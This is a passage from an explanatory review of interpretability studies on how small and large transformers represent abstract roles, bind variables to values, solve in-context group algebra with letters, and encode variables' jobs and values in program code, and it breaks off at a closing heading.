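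The researchers describe the early solution as statistical but don't work out its details. The network may have learned a separate rule for each token, like the network that learns to repeat the letters a to m one at a time. It could then recognise a repeated "iac" and a repeated "ptest" without having a vector that works for both.

A far smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, reached a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) also found that a small network can learn abstract patterns. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, their two-layer model learned an abstract template and continued it correctly.

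### A network without attention

Li and Webb tested whether a network needs attention to represent roles by training a plain MLP, which has no attention heads and receives all the tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the MLP reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. They conclude that varied data matter more than architecture.

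In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied templates such as "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", where any name can replace α and β. They proved that an ordinary MLP fails on names absent from training, however much data it gets. A wide enough transformer succeeds on such names if the training data are sufficiently varied.

The two results are compatible because they concern different tests. Li and Webb's 5 million training prompts each contained four different tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so every token appeared in about 2,000 prompts on average. The MLP could therefore learn how to treat each token, which the proof doesn't rule out. A flip rate of 100% shows that a network uses a common role for the tokens it knows, but not that it could extend this role to a symbol it has never seen, which Marcus would require.

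The intervention was also less precise in the MLP. In a transformer, Li and Webb could change only the activation at the third token. An MLP has no separate activation for each token, so they had to change its whole internal state. The result is good evidence that the MLP represents the rule in a general way, but weaker evidence that it attaches a role to a particular token.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a symbol that was absent from training unless researchers adjust the architecture. A network may therefore recognise a new symbol's role but be unable to output that symbol as its answer.

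### Binding under the same conditions

Li and Webb also trained networks on the task with names and attributes ("Alice friendly Bob tall Bob"), using arbitrary tokens. They averaged the activations at the final name separately for prompts that repeated the first name and prompts that repeated the second, then swapped the averages. They counted an answer as flipped if the network gave the other name's attribute.

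The flip rate was 23% with five tokens and close to 100% with all larger vocabularies, and a plain MLP also reached 100%. When some tokens appeared only as names and others only as attributes, the flip rate fell from 100% without bias to 44% at full bias. This bias helps the network less than in the ABA/ABB task, because knowing that "Bob" is always a name and "tall" always an attribute doesn't reveal whether Bob is tall. A network with a 44% flip rate may therefore still bind correctly by another method, such as matching copied names, which swapping first and second wouldn't disrupt.

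### What this could mean for algebra

School algebra resembles the biased training sets because the letter x is nearly always an unknown and a digit never is. A model could learn this as a fact about the token x without developing a general representation of unknowns. Similarly, in assignments like "a = 7, b = 3", letters are always names and digits are always values, as in the binding task at full bias. There are also only 26 letters to use as names, fewer than the smallest vocabulary in the ABA/ABB experiments.

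The measure of diversity that Boix-Adserà and colleagues use in their proof makes this more concrete. It is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\text{probability that the most common name fills a role}},$$

and one part of their upper limit on a transformer's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. For a template with one unknown and 26 equally common letters, $\rho$ is 26. If x is the unknown in 80% of problems, $\rho$ is only 1.25, and that part of the limit is about 4.6 times as large. This is a limit for an idealised one-layer transformer, so the actual error could be much smaller.

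A model trained only on school algebra might therefore treat x as an unknown because of its spelling, and perform worse when an unfamiliar symbol replaces it. Nobody has tested this, though the failures of Smolensky and colleagues' small networks on capital-letter symbols give it some support.

The inference is much weaker for large language models, which train on far more than algebra. In program code almost any word can name a variable, while in ordinary prose "a" is an article and "x" can mark a box. This variety, combined with long training, may be enough for models to separate the role from the letter. Hao and colleagues found that renaming variables in competition problems reduced performance only slightly, which supports this possibility, but their result concerns only the models' answers.

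A direct test would train two networks on the same algebra problems, one with only x, y and z as variable names and the other with names drawn from thousands of words. If the inference is right, both networks should do well on familiar names, but a vector that turns a known quantity into an unknown should work reliably only in the second, at least early in training.

### Whether A is a variable

In algebra, the ABA pattern most closely resembles a function. ABA amounts to $f(A,B)=A$, and ABB to $f(A,B)=B$. Within each pattern, every group supplies new arguments to the same function. In this sense A works like a function's parameter. Yang and colleagues have good grounds for calling it a variable, because the model represents it in much the same way whatever token fills it and appears to use it to find content stored elsewhere.

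But the A in the ABA pattern has no name in the text. It is whatever comes first in its group, whereas the letter a in "b + a" refers to the same variable wherever it appears. A is closer to the label "first variable in the list", which models also use to look up bindings. The model also only has to repeat a token, while algebra requires operations that combine variables, such as rewriting A + A as 2A. These experiments don't show that a model could do this with its roles.

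Prompts with named roles could show whether a model tracks a role by its name or by its position. For example, one group could read "p = iac, q = ilege, p is iac" and the next "q = yi, p = ptest, p is ptest". A representation of "first" would give the wrong answer in the second group, while a representation of p would give the right one in both. The ABA/ABB task also can't test whether a model distinguishes variables from numbers, because any token can fill either role.

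The abstraction heads' outputs contain traces of "iac", which is a further reason to doubt that they act as variables in the algebraic sense, since a variable in algebra carries no trace of its value. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks implement symbol systems only approximately, and Griffiths and colleagues point out that researchers still lack an account of when one kind of system counts as implementing another. In Llama-3.1 70B, the degree of abstraction seems to matter for whether the model solves a problem. The correlation between the symbolic induction heads' outputs and the role prediction was 0.63 on problems the model solved and 0.49 on those it got wrong.

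## Small transformers trained on letters without fixed values

Two studies trained small transformers from scratch on texts in which each letter's meaning changes from one text to the next, to keep the networks from relying on fixed facts about a letter such as x. In one study, the text gives every letter a value, either directly or through other letters. In the other, the text never gives any values, and the network has to calculate with the letters themselves. Both studies used actual letters, but neither tested large language models.

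### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line such as "#e:", which asks for the value of e. The variables are the 26 lowercase letters, and the values are the digits from 0 to 9. An assignment sets a variable either to a digit or to another variable. A shorter program in the same format could look like this:

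| Line | Text | On the way from e to its value? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 3 | No |
| 2 | d = b | No |
| 3 | a = 7 | Yes, third step |
| 4 | c = a | Yes, second step |
| 5 | e = c | Yes, first step |
| 6 | f = c | No, it branches off at c |
| 7 | #e: | The question |

A person answering by hand would start with e. Line 5 sets e to c, line 4 sets c to a, and line 3 sets a to 7, so the answer is 7. Lines 1, 2 and 6 are distractors. The first two form a separate chain, and line 6 leads to the same 7 but isn't needed for the answer.

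The researchers needed several attempts to create programs that require this kind of lookup. When they generated programs in simpler ways, networks avoided the lookup by using shortcuts, such as choosing the digit at the end of the longest chain. The final method makes long chains more likely to grow (a chain of three links is 27 times as likely to gain another link as a chain of one), so most programs contain several long chains. It also includes equal numbers of questions that need one, two, three and four steps.

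The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. It trained on 450,000 of these programs and nothing else. By the end of training, it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

### Two shortcuts before the general method

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%, close to chance with ten digits. The network had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps, because the network had found two shortcuts. It answered with the digit on line 1, or with the digit on line 2 if that line had one. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2.

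In the example, the line-1 shortcut gives 3, which is the right answer for d and the wrong one for e. It often works because chains that begin early can grow longer, so the digit at the end of a long chain tends to be near the top. Questions that need only one step improved more slowly, since their answer can be on any line. These shortcuts don't use the letter in the question, although an accuracy of 56% could be mistaken for partial success at binding.

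In the last phase, accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. In the paper's text, this phase runs from step 34,000 to step 105,400, but in its figures the transition begins at step 14,000. Five more networks with different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

Wu and colleagues also left 10% of the letter-digit combinations out of a network's training data, then tested it on programs that included them. The network learned just as well, which is evidence against it having a separate feature for each pair.

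### How the digit reaches the question

To find out how the trained network gets its answer, the researchers patched its residual stream, one token and one layer at a time, with activations from a second run where the chain ended in a different digit. In the example, line 3 would become "a = 9", and a successful patch would change the answer from 7 to 9.

They focused on the token to the right of each equals sign. In "c = a", the a comes after the c, so its residual stream can contain both the name c and the value the network has found for it. In most programs where the shortcut fails, patching worked at one token after another along the chain. In the example, these tokens would be the 7, the a on line 4, the c on line 5, the e in the question and the colon, where the network gives its answer.

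Two attention heads in layers 6 and 7 mattered most for the first move along the chain. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 handled most of the second and third moves, and three more in layer 11 carried the result to the colon. One head, in layer 8, took part in both the second and third moves, so the network has a lookup operation that works at more than one place in a chain.

The network never stopped using the line-1 shortcut. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had at least two links, the network usually moved the digit straight to the colon in its earliest layers. This hurts accuracy on unfamiliar programs. The network did well on programs with 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply below 14 lines and above 17. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method builds on the shortcuts rather than replacing them. Their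 results support this only for the line-1 shortcut, because the network stopped using the line-2 shortcut after the early phase.

How the network handles longer chains is harder to explain. It answered programs with four links correctly, but no patch beyond the second token of the chain changed the answer. It also did well on chains of up to 13 links, provided the answer wasn't on the first two lines, even though its 12 layers are too few to follow 13 links at one per layer.

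The model might double the number of steps it can follow with each layer. If it replaces the letter on the right of each line with whatever that letter's own line contains, "e = c" becomes "e = a" in a single layer. Repeating this gives links that cover two steps, then four, then eight. The model could then skip some of the tokens that the researchers patched when it answers the question, which would also explain the missing signal. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't test it.

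### Separate places for names and digits

The most direct evidence about variables and values comes from the residual stream at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. Wu and colleagues reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 components with principal component analysis, then trained one linear probe on these components to predict the digit on the right and another to predict the letter on the left. A penalty on the probes' weights forced each to rely on few components, and the digit probe used 10 while the letter probe used 26.

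The researchers then swapped only these components between two programs. Replacing the digit components at the 7 in "a = 7" with those from "a = 9" should change the value to 9 but keep the name. Replacing the name components with those from "k = 7" should attach the 7 to k instead. The swaps had the expected effect 92.17% of the time for digits and 87.08% for names. The paper describes the name swap only briefly, which makes its result harder to interpret.

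Since the token 7 doesn't contain the variable's name, an attention head must have copied the name there, and the swap shows that the network uses it. The copied-name scheme predicts this. The probes also recovered the digit and the name from different components, although the researchers don't report whether the two sets of components overlap.

It's less clear whether the network separates letters from digits. The probe for names targeted whatever was on the left of the equals sign, and the probe for digits targeted what was on the right, so the two subspaces might instead represent "name of this line" and "content of this line". A line such as "c = a", with a letter on both sides, could distinguish these explanations. If the a uses the same components as the c, the network sorts by kind of symbol; otherwise, it sorts by role.

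The researchers also looked for a complete table of variables by training probes to read off every letter's current value at the end of each line. The best layer gave the right digit for only 30.87% of the assigned letters and the whole table for 8.90% of lines. They suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. This can't be quite right for the earlier lines, because the question comes last and information only flows forwards. When the network processes line 2, it has no information that could rule out a question about d. A better reading is that it processes every line but leaves each binding where it is.

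### Algebra with sixteen letters

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers only on letters, which stood for members of a group but had no fixed values. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. The operation is associative, so (xy)z always equals x(yz). One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

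A clock with three hours is a small example. Its members are 0, 1 and 2, and counting starts again at 0 after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. If p stands for 0, k for 1 and d for 2, the full table is:

| | p | k | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | p | k | d |
| **k** | k | d | p |
| **d** | d | p | k |

The network reads a list of facts such as "kp = k, kk = d", without the numbers behind the letters, and has to complete the last fact, for example "kd =". The letters get new meanings in every list, so k could be 1 on a three-hour clock in one list and a quarter turn of a square in the next. The training groups were clocks with three to ten hours, plus the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. One list can mix several groups, each with its own letters.

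The main network has four layers with eight attention heads each, and it trained on lists of 200 facts. In such lists, about 90% of the questions repeat or reverse an earlier fact, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a network can do algebra. Todd and colleagues therefore tested five strategies separately, removing facts that would let the network use an easier strategy. The examples in the table use the three-hour clock.

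| Strategy | Facts in the text | Question and answer | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | kd = p | kd = p | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commuted copying | dk = p | kd = p | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | kp = k | pd = d | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | kp = k, kk = d | kd = p | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | kk = d, kd = p, kp = k | dd = k | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

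In the identity strategy, p leaves k unchanged, so it must leave d unchanged too. Cancellation relies on a rule that, in a group, combining k with two different letters always gives two different results. Each letter therefore appears once in every row and column of the table, as in Sudoku. If kp is k and kk is d, only p remains for kd. Associativity takes several steps. Since d = kk, we get dd = (kk)d = k(kd) = kp = k.

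An accuracy of 60% on associativity is weak evidence that the network can reason in this way. In the example, kd = p already rules out p as the answer to dd, so a network that guesses between k and d would be right half the time. Networks of other sizes that learned the rest of the task scored from 52% to 88% on associativity, so the low accuracy depends partly on the network.

Questions that the network can't answer by either kind of copying test algebra better. Averaged over lists of different lengths, the identity strategy could solve 28.7% of these questions, cancellation another 39.1%, and associativity another 16.9%. The network answered 87.3% correctly. The researchers later traced how the network carries out the first two strategies, but these cover only 67.8% of the questions. The network must therefore get many answers in other ways, perhaps including guessing after it rules out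 some of the options.

### A head that copies without checking

To find the parts responsible for copying, Todd and colleagues patched one attention head at a time from a list where copying works into a list where it doesn't. They measured each head's indirect effect, the change in the probability of the target letter:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P(\text{target}\mid\text{head patched})-P(\text{target}\mid\text{no patch}).$$

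One head in the last layer, head 3.6, had an average effect of 0.91, meaning that the patch raised the letter's probability by 91 percentage points. No other head exceeded 0.08. Head 3.6 also had an effect of 0.48 for commuted copying, where no other head had a strong effect. When the model has to complete "kd =", the head copies the p from an earlier "kd = p" or, if there is none, from "dk = p".

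The second step is valid on a clock but not always for a square, where turning and then flipping can give a different result from flipping and then turning. The head does not adjust for this difference. In lists about rotations and reflections where only a reversed fact was available, the letter it promoted most matched the letter it attended to 97% of the time but was correct only 32.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a false fact, the head promoted the false answer too. This copying is symbolic in the limited sense that it works for any letter, but it involves no algebra.

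### Recognising the identity

For identity questions, the network combines two operations. In the three-hour clock, one head in the last layer raises the scores of both letters in "pd =" as possible answers. Head 3.6 attends to earlier facts that involve the identity, such as "kp = k", and lowers the score of p, leaving d as the answer.

Principal component analysis of the last attention layer's output separated questions containing an identity from all others along a single direction, regardless of the letters or group used. The researchers added this direction to the activation in 5,000 lists whose questions did not contain an identity. The network then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, but favoured both about equally. The direction therefore seems to represent "the answer is in the question" rather than "a particular letter is the identity".

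To control which letter the network output, they also inserted a false fact. Suppose the question is "kd =", whose answer is p. The false fact "kp = p" suggests that k is the identity, in which case kd would be d. With both changes, the network gave the answer implied by the false fact 96.1% of the time when the fact concerned the left letter, and 79.6% when it concerned the right one. When a false fact had caused a wrong answer, moving the activation the opposite way restored the correct answer in 97.0% of cases.

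This is good evidence that the network can compute with variables without having their values. It has no information about whether k stands for a number on a clock or a turn of a square, and it applies the same rule in either case. The false facts also change a letter's role in the list without changing the letters in the question, so those letters alone can't explain the new answers.

### Ruling out answers

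Cancellation requires the set of all letters in the group and the set of letters that earlier facts rule out. For "kd =" in the example, these are {p, k, d} and {k, d}, so the answer is p. Todd and colleagues tested whether the network represents the two sets separately by taking one set from each of two lists.

| | Letters in the group | Letters ruled out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | p, k, d | k, d | p |
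| Second list | p, d, h | p, d | h |
| Group from the first, exclusions from the second | p, k, d | p, d | k |

In this example, neither list has k as its answer, so copying a finished answer can't produce it. The researchers looked for a part of the last attention layer's output that contains only the letters of the group. They replaced the output $a_2$ in the second list with

$$W a_1+(I-W)\,a_2,$$

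where $a_1$ is the output in the first list, $W$ keeps the part of a vector inside a chosen subspace, and $I-W$ keeps the rest. They trained the subspace so that the network would give the mixed answer. With 16 dimensions, it did so in 99.9% of new cases.

Training chose the subspace to produce this result, but that alone doesn't explain its success, because subspaces trained the same way in most other parts of the network had little effect. A second subspace, for the excluded letters, also worked almost perfectly when the researchers left out identity questions. With those included, it reached only about 75%, which fits the finding that the network handles the identity by other means.

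Several heads build the set of excluded letters. For the question "kd =", one head mostly attends to the answers of earlier facts that begin with k, and another to the answers of earlier facts with d in second place. Both lower the scores of those answer letters.

Elimination also works outside groups. In a quasigroup, each letter still appears once in every row and column of the table, but the operation doesn't have to be associative. The network had never trained on quasigroups and got at most 50% of non-copying questions about them right. On the questions where elimination leaves a single answer, it reached 100% with about 50 facts. It did very badly on magmas, whose operation doesn't have to follow any rules, so elimination can't rule out any answers.

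The network learned these skills in an order that fits how they work. It first learned to recognise which letters belong together and to raise the scores of letters in the question, then learned copying, and then commuted copying. Identity and cancellation questions improved together after that, perhaps because both require lowering the scores of wrong letters. Associativity came last. Networks trained with more groups per list did better on questions without copying, consistent with other evidence that varied data favour general methods.

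### Letters have no place on the circle

Networks trained on similar arithmetic with one fixed token per number learn a different solution. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed small transformers that add on a clock (modular addition) and found that they turn addition into rotation around a circle, using periodic components called Fourier features. This resembles the Clock algorithm proposed for pretrained models. On the three-hour clock, the tokens 0, 1 and 2 could have the angles 0°, 120° and 240°.

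This works because the token 1 always has the same angle, so its embedding can store it. The letter k needs 120° in a list where it stands for 1 and 240° in a list where it stands for 2, so its embedding can't store its angle. A network could still work out the angles from the facts and then rotate, but this network's poor scores on the associativity questions suggest that it doesn't. These questions would be easy with that method. In the example, the three facts determine the angles of k and d up to a swap of direction, and dd = k follows in either direction.

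Fixed meanings make the circle possible but don't determine which solution a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found two ways of using the circle in one network, and found that networks trained on permutations relied on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of repeating components to the random starting weights.

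When the text states the letters' values, a network can look them up and add them using a circular representation. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small model that performs modular addition with assigned variables. The input to one neuron in the model's second MLP layer almost exactly matched a theoretical Fourier feature. The model seems to replace the letters with their numbers and then add them as if the problem had been written with numbers. A network can therefore use Fourier features even when letters have no fixed values, as long as it can find a number to substitute for each letter.

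### Looking up a value and doing without one

The two main studies cover different parts of handling variables. Wu and colleagues' network keeps letters distinct and binds them to digits, but it never calculates, because every answer is already in the program. Todd and colleagues' network does calculate, but it has no values to look up. Its vocabulary contains no digits, so it can't be used to test whether a network distinguishes variables from numbers.

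Neither network seems to build a table of what each letter stands for. The first leaves each binding on its own line. In the second, head 3.6 goes back to the earlier facts when a question requires it, although the network could record once that p is the identity. A search for a feature meaning "p is the identity" at the letter p might find nothing, even if the network uses this information correctly.

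The subspace had 26 components for 26 letters in the first network and 16 dimensions for 16 letters in the second, which suggests that each letter has its own direction. The networks have to learn these directions in training, and neither study tested a letter that was absent from training, as Gary Marcus's argument would require. Experience with a letter may matter. Todd and colleagues never let the letter *a* stand for the identity during training, and the probe for whether *a* was among the excluded letters was the least accurate of the 16, at 77% compared with 81–87% for the rest.

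### Would a large model learn the same methods?

Both tasks nearly forced the networks to learn these methods. Wu and colleagues changed their programs until the known shortcuts stopped working, and Todd and colleagues assigned letters at random, so storing their meanings in embeddings was useless. A large language model might never need these methods, because it learns from text in which 7 always means seven, x is usually an unknown, and many problems resemble earlier ones.

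The objection doesn't affect the older question of whether a network without built-in variables can learn to use them, because these networks did. It is much stronger against using these networks as evidence about large models, and it applies more to one of the two studies than to the other.

Large models probably look up values partly as the small network does, and there is independent evidence for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that pretrained models use retrieval by name, which is much like the small network's lookup, although they combine it with other methods. Zhao and Du found that attention from a variable's use to its definition is concentrated in a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When they switched off eight of these heads, Llama's accuracy at filling in a missing variable in Python fell from 33.5% to 26.5%, compared with 29.5% when they switched off eight random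 heads. Qwen's fell from 89.0% to 85.3%, compared with 88.2% for random heads. The heads contribute to accuracy, but Qwen in particular can answer most questions without them.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for the identity and cancellation strategies. Results from small networks can carry over to larger ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that predictions from models with under 100 million parameters largely held in 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. But those predictions were about which architectures perform better, not how a network solves a problem internally.

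Small networks can also lack abilities that large ones have. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) mainly studies how pretrained models handle addition in which every answer is one too high. A small transformer trained on ordinary addition scored 98.3% on that task but almost zero on the altered version, even though each prompt included five worked examples.

Researchers could test whether a large model uses the algebra strategies without training anything. They could give it lists of facts with random letters, ask only questions that rule out copying, and check whether the false fact "kp = p" changes its answer to "kd =" from p to d. If it does, they could look for heads that promote both letters in the question and then suppress one. The model should answer without writing any steps, because it could use them to assign numbers to the letters and calculate with those.

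## Variables and their values in program code

Large language models are trained on a lot of program code. Programmers name the variables in this code, and researchers can find each variable's true value by running the program. Each variable also has a role, such as counting the passes through a loop, adding up the data or keeping the largest number so far. A model could therefore represent both a variable's role and its current value.

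### What a variable is for

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* tests whether models represent the job a variable does in a program. It uses eleven categories of job from Jorma Sajaniemi's work on the psychology of programming. Sajaniemi calls them "roles", a different sense of the word from the role in a role-filler pair, which is a place in a structure. A *stepper* goes through a series of values that is predictable from the start, like a loop counter. A *gatherer* accumulates data, a *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value so far, and a *fixed value* never changes after its first assignment.

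The researchers wrote rules that assign these jobs from the source code without running it, and applied them to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The rules labelled about half of the 3.5 million variables, and three-quarters of the labels were "fixed value". The probes learned from these labels, which were imperfect. On 660 variables, chosen to include difficult cases, a human annotator agreed with 86% of the labels, but the rules found only 68% of the jobs that the annotator identified.

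To make the test harder, the researchers paired each variable with a similar-looking one that lacked the label. They trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In a line such as "x += step", the variable's name comes before the expression that determines its job, so they added another mention, such as "print(x)", after the line and read the activations there.

The first column of results shows how often a probe scores a variable with the job above one without it. The second shows how often the probe scores the original program above an edited one in which the variable no longer has that job. Chance is 50% for both.

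| What the probe reads | Variables with and without the job | Original and edited program |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 91% | 81–88% |
| SAE reconstruction | 86–88% | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 85–88% | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 72–78% | 62–71% |

In one edit, the loop's original line "x += step", where x is a stepper, becomes "x += step + abs(dy)", which makes x a gatherer because dy depends on the data. The variable's name and nearly all the surrounding text stay the same. A simple classifier that saw only fragments of the code up to the same point ranked 75% of these pairs correctly. The full activations did better than this classifier, but a single SAE feature did worse, so these results don't support treating one feature as the model's representation of a variable's job.

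Even the probes on full activations responded to the edits only partly. In yes-or-no decisions, they still assigned the old job to 68–71% of the edited variables. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after an edit counts as a correct ranking, but it can still be above the cut-off for a yes, such as 0.5. When the probes read activations at the variable's own name in the edited line, they ranked only 50–59% of the pairs correctly, because the model hadn't yet read the rest of the line.

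### New names for old variables

Names such as "total" and "i" could reveal a variable's job, so the researchers replaced the names of both variables with neutral ones in 100 pairs per job. The ranking accuracy of the probes on full activations fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%, while a classifier given only the names fell from 60% to 49%. The probes' yes-or-no decisions were less stable, changing for 11–12% of the variables.

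This is good evidence that the probes don't depend mainly on the variable's name. But the comments and all other names stayed in place, so a loop over "prices" could still suggest that the renamed variable holds a sum.

Misleading names are a stricter test than neutral ones because they supply a false clue instead of just removing one. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses both to test whether models can predict what a program does when it runs. Its neutral names include "var1", and one misleading name is "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* summarises an earlier study in which random and misleading names both harmed code search and the detection of duplicate code, and misleading names were often worse. Models evidently use names as clues even when the program's structure would be enough.

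*More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) describes the reverse task, in which three models had to spot meaningless replacement names in 175,864 pieces of code and then suggest better ones. The models were best at spotting these names when they could inspect the code freely, but they suggested the best replacements when given the surrounding class and the directly connected function calls. The lines that use a variable may therefore not be enough to tell what it is for.

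### Changing a variable's job

In the study of jobs, researchers tested whether models use this information by changing SAE features while the models wrote short Python programs. They first looked at tasks where the reference solution used a certain job and the model's normal solution did not. Adding the matching feature in Gemma 2 2B introduced the job in at most 19% of these cases. In one hand-picked success, Gemma 3 4B replaced a function that only returned 0 with a working search for the most common item.

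Removing features had a larger effect but usually broke the program. In Gemma 3 12B, removal eliminated the job in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Neither method was clearly better than random directions at changing the job while leaving a working program. The researchers also tried to choose an intervention strength that would do little harm to correctness, but in ten of eleven combinations of model and job, the best strength was zero.

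These failures are weak evidence that models don't use the information. A variable's job depends on its starting value, its updates and its later use, so changing that job means changing several parts of the program together. If the task is to compute a sum and the intervention prevents the model from writing a gatherer, the model needs another solution, such as Python's built-in "sum". A direction could help produce the original solution without being able to produce the alternative.

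### A job without a value

A short loop shows that a variable's job and its value are different facts:

```
count = 0
total = 0
for x in data:
    count += 1
    total += x
```

If the data are 1, 1 and 1, *count* and *total* both end at 3, although *count* is a stepper and *total* is a gatherer. If the data are 4, 1 and 2, *total* ends at 7 but is still a gatherer. So neither a variable's role nor its final value determines the other.

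A model can also have information about a variable's job without any information about its value. In one program from the study, *total* adds up how long a function takes over 100 runs. The times aren't in the program's text, so a probe that recognises *total* as a gatherer can't be reading its value. This supports part of the claim that models can work with variables without using their values, though the study tests what information probes can read, not whether the model calculates with that information.

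It's less clear whether the model attaches the job to the variable. The probe might only detect that the program has just added data to something. Inserting "print(count)" or "print(total)" after the same loop would test this, since the preceding code is identical. The study describes similar pairs, but its main results compare variables from different programs. The study also doesn't probe for values, so it can't show whether jobs and values occupy separate parts of the activations.

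Models can also predict a program's output correctly but get the values of its variables wrong. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for the outputs of programs and for the values of variables partway through. When GPT-5 was not asked to reason step by step, it predicted the output correctly for every version of the program and every test input on 84.6% of problems, but it correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate steps. When asked to reason step by step, it correctly answered 64.9% of those questions.

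Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution", but the comparison is uneven because they told the models that wrote the questions to pick the most error-prone step, which may make the questions harder than the final output. The older Claude 3.7 also answered 61.9% of the questions correctly without being asked to reason, although it got all the outputs right on only 12.1% of problems. This reversal suggests the two scores partly measure different things, perhaps including how each model handles the question format.

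### Two baselines for reading a value

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) trained probes to predict the values of variables from the activations of four code models. Most of their experiments use lists of names and assigned tasks, but for this one they ran standard Python exercises and recorded the final value of a variable in each. The models themselves answered 70–75% of the questions correctly.

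They compared the probes with two kinds of guessing. The *vocabulary baseline* is the accuracy from picking any of the $|V|$ possible values at random, and the *present-set baseline* is the accuracy from picking one of the $K$ values that appear in the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}=0.10,\qquad \frac{1}{K}\approx 0.31.$$

The success threshold, set before the experiment, was twice the vocabulary baseline. Three of the four models passed, and the reported accuracies were about 28–37%, or 2.8 to 3.7 times that baseline. But these accuracies are only 0.9 to 1.2 times the present-set baseline, which is the accuracy of guessing among the numbers in the text. The confidence intervals for all four models included the present-set baseline, so the probes may have learned only which numbers were in the text.

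### A three-line program

Consider this program, with whole numbers from 0 to 9 as the possible values:

```
a = 7
b = 3
a = a - 4
```

The final value of a is 3. A model that runs the program in its activations has to subtract 4 from 7 to get it. A probe can do fairly well even if the model doesn't do this subtraction, because 3 is already in the text as the value of b. If the activations encode only that 7, 3 and 4 have appeared, a probe that picks one of them at random will be right a third of the time, which is 3.3 times the vocabulary baseline but equal to the present-set baseline.

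Changing the last line changes what a successful probe would show:

| Last line | Final value of a | Guess among visible numbers | Always pick the latest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 4 | Right 33% of the time | Right |
| a = a - 4 | 3 | Right 33% of the time | Wrong |
| a = a - 5 | 2 | Always wrong | Wrong |

The last version is the best test, because neither shortcut can produce a 2. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes on their executed programs chose the true value more often than the latest value (25% against 12%). The probes therefore weren't simply reading the latest number, though they could still have guessed among the other numbers.

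Even the last version doesn't rule out that the probe does the subtraction. Suppose the activation contains one entry $p$ for the old value of a and another entry $q$ for the number to subtract. A linear probe can give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$s(c)=c\,(p-q)-\frac{c^2}{2},$$

which is highest when $c=p-q$. With $p=7$ and $q=5$, the scores for 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the probe answers 2. The model has only stored 7 and 5, and the probe has calculated the rest. This is a realistic concern because models represent the size of a number partly along a straight line.

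In two other tests by Ravulapalli and Chadha, probes also recovered information about the visible text more reliably than computed values. In stories about objects moving between boxes, probes recovered the original contents 54–87% of the time and the current contents 0–29% of the time. In Python exercises that ask for a function's output, probes recovered the input at 12.7 to 16 times chance and the output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. But the models made only 7 to 12 errors on those exercises, too few to show whether the activations hold the right output when the model gives a wrong one.

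### Steering towards the wrong value

A stronger test is to push the model towards the value that the probe found. If the model's answer is wrong and the probe disagrees with it, Ravulapalli and Chadha change the activation $h$ to

$$h+0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,d,$$

where $d$ is a unit vector that points from the model's answer towards the probe's answer. This worked well on their lists of names and tasks. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, it corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction of the same length. Early in training, it corrected only 56 of 298, while pushing towards the known right answer corrected 239. The model therefore already responded to such pushes, and better probe answers may explain much of the later improvement.

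The *wrong-content control* pushes the activation towards a value that is neither the model's answer nor the right one. If the content of the push matters, this should harm the model's answers. It did in all 18 runs on artificial lists. But on executed Python programs, pushing towards a wrong value also corrected errors in every model. In the clearest case, a DeepSeek model, pushing towards the probe's value corrected 49% of errors and pushing towards the wrong value corrected 33%.

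The probe's value still did 16 percentage points better, so the choice of value may matter somewhat. But a large part of the repair doesn't depend on finding the right value. One possible reason is that any such push moves the activation away from the model's wrong answer. With only about three numbers in the text, that may be enough for the model to give the right one. Another possible reason is that the probe's directions for the different values are inaccurate. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

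### When the model's own scores contain the answer

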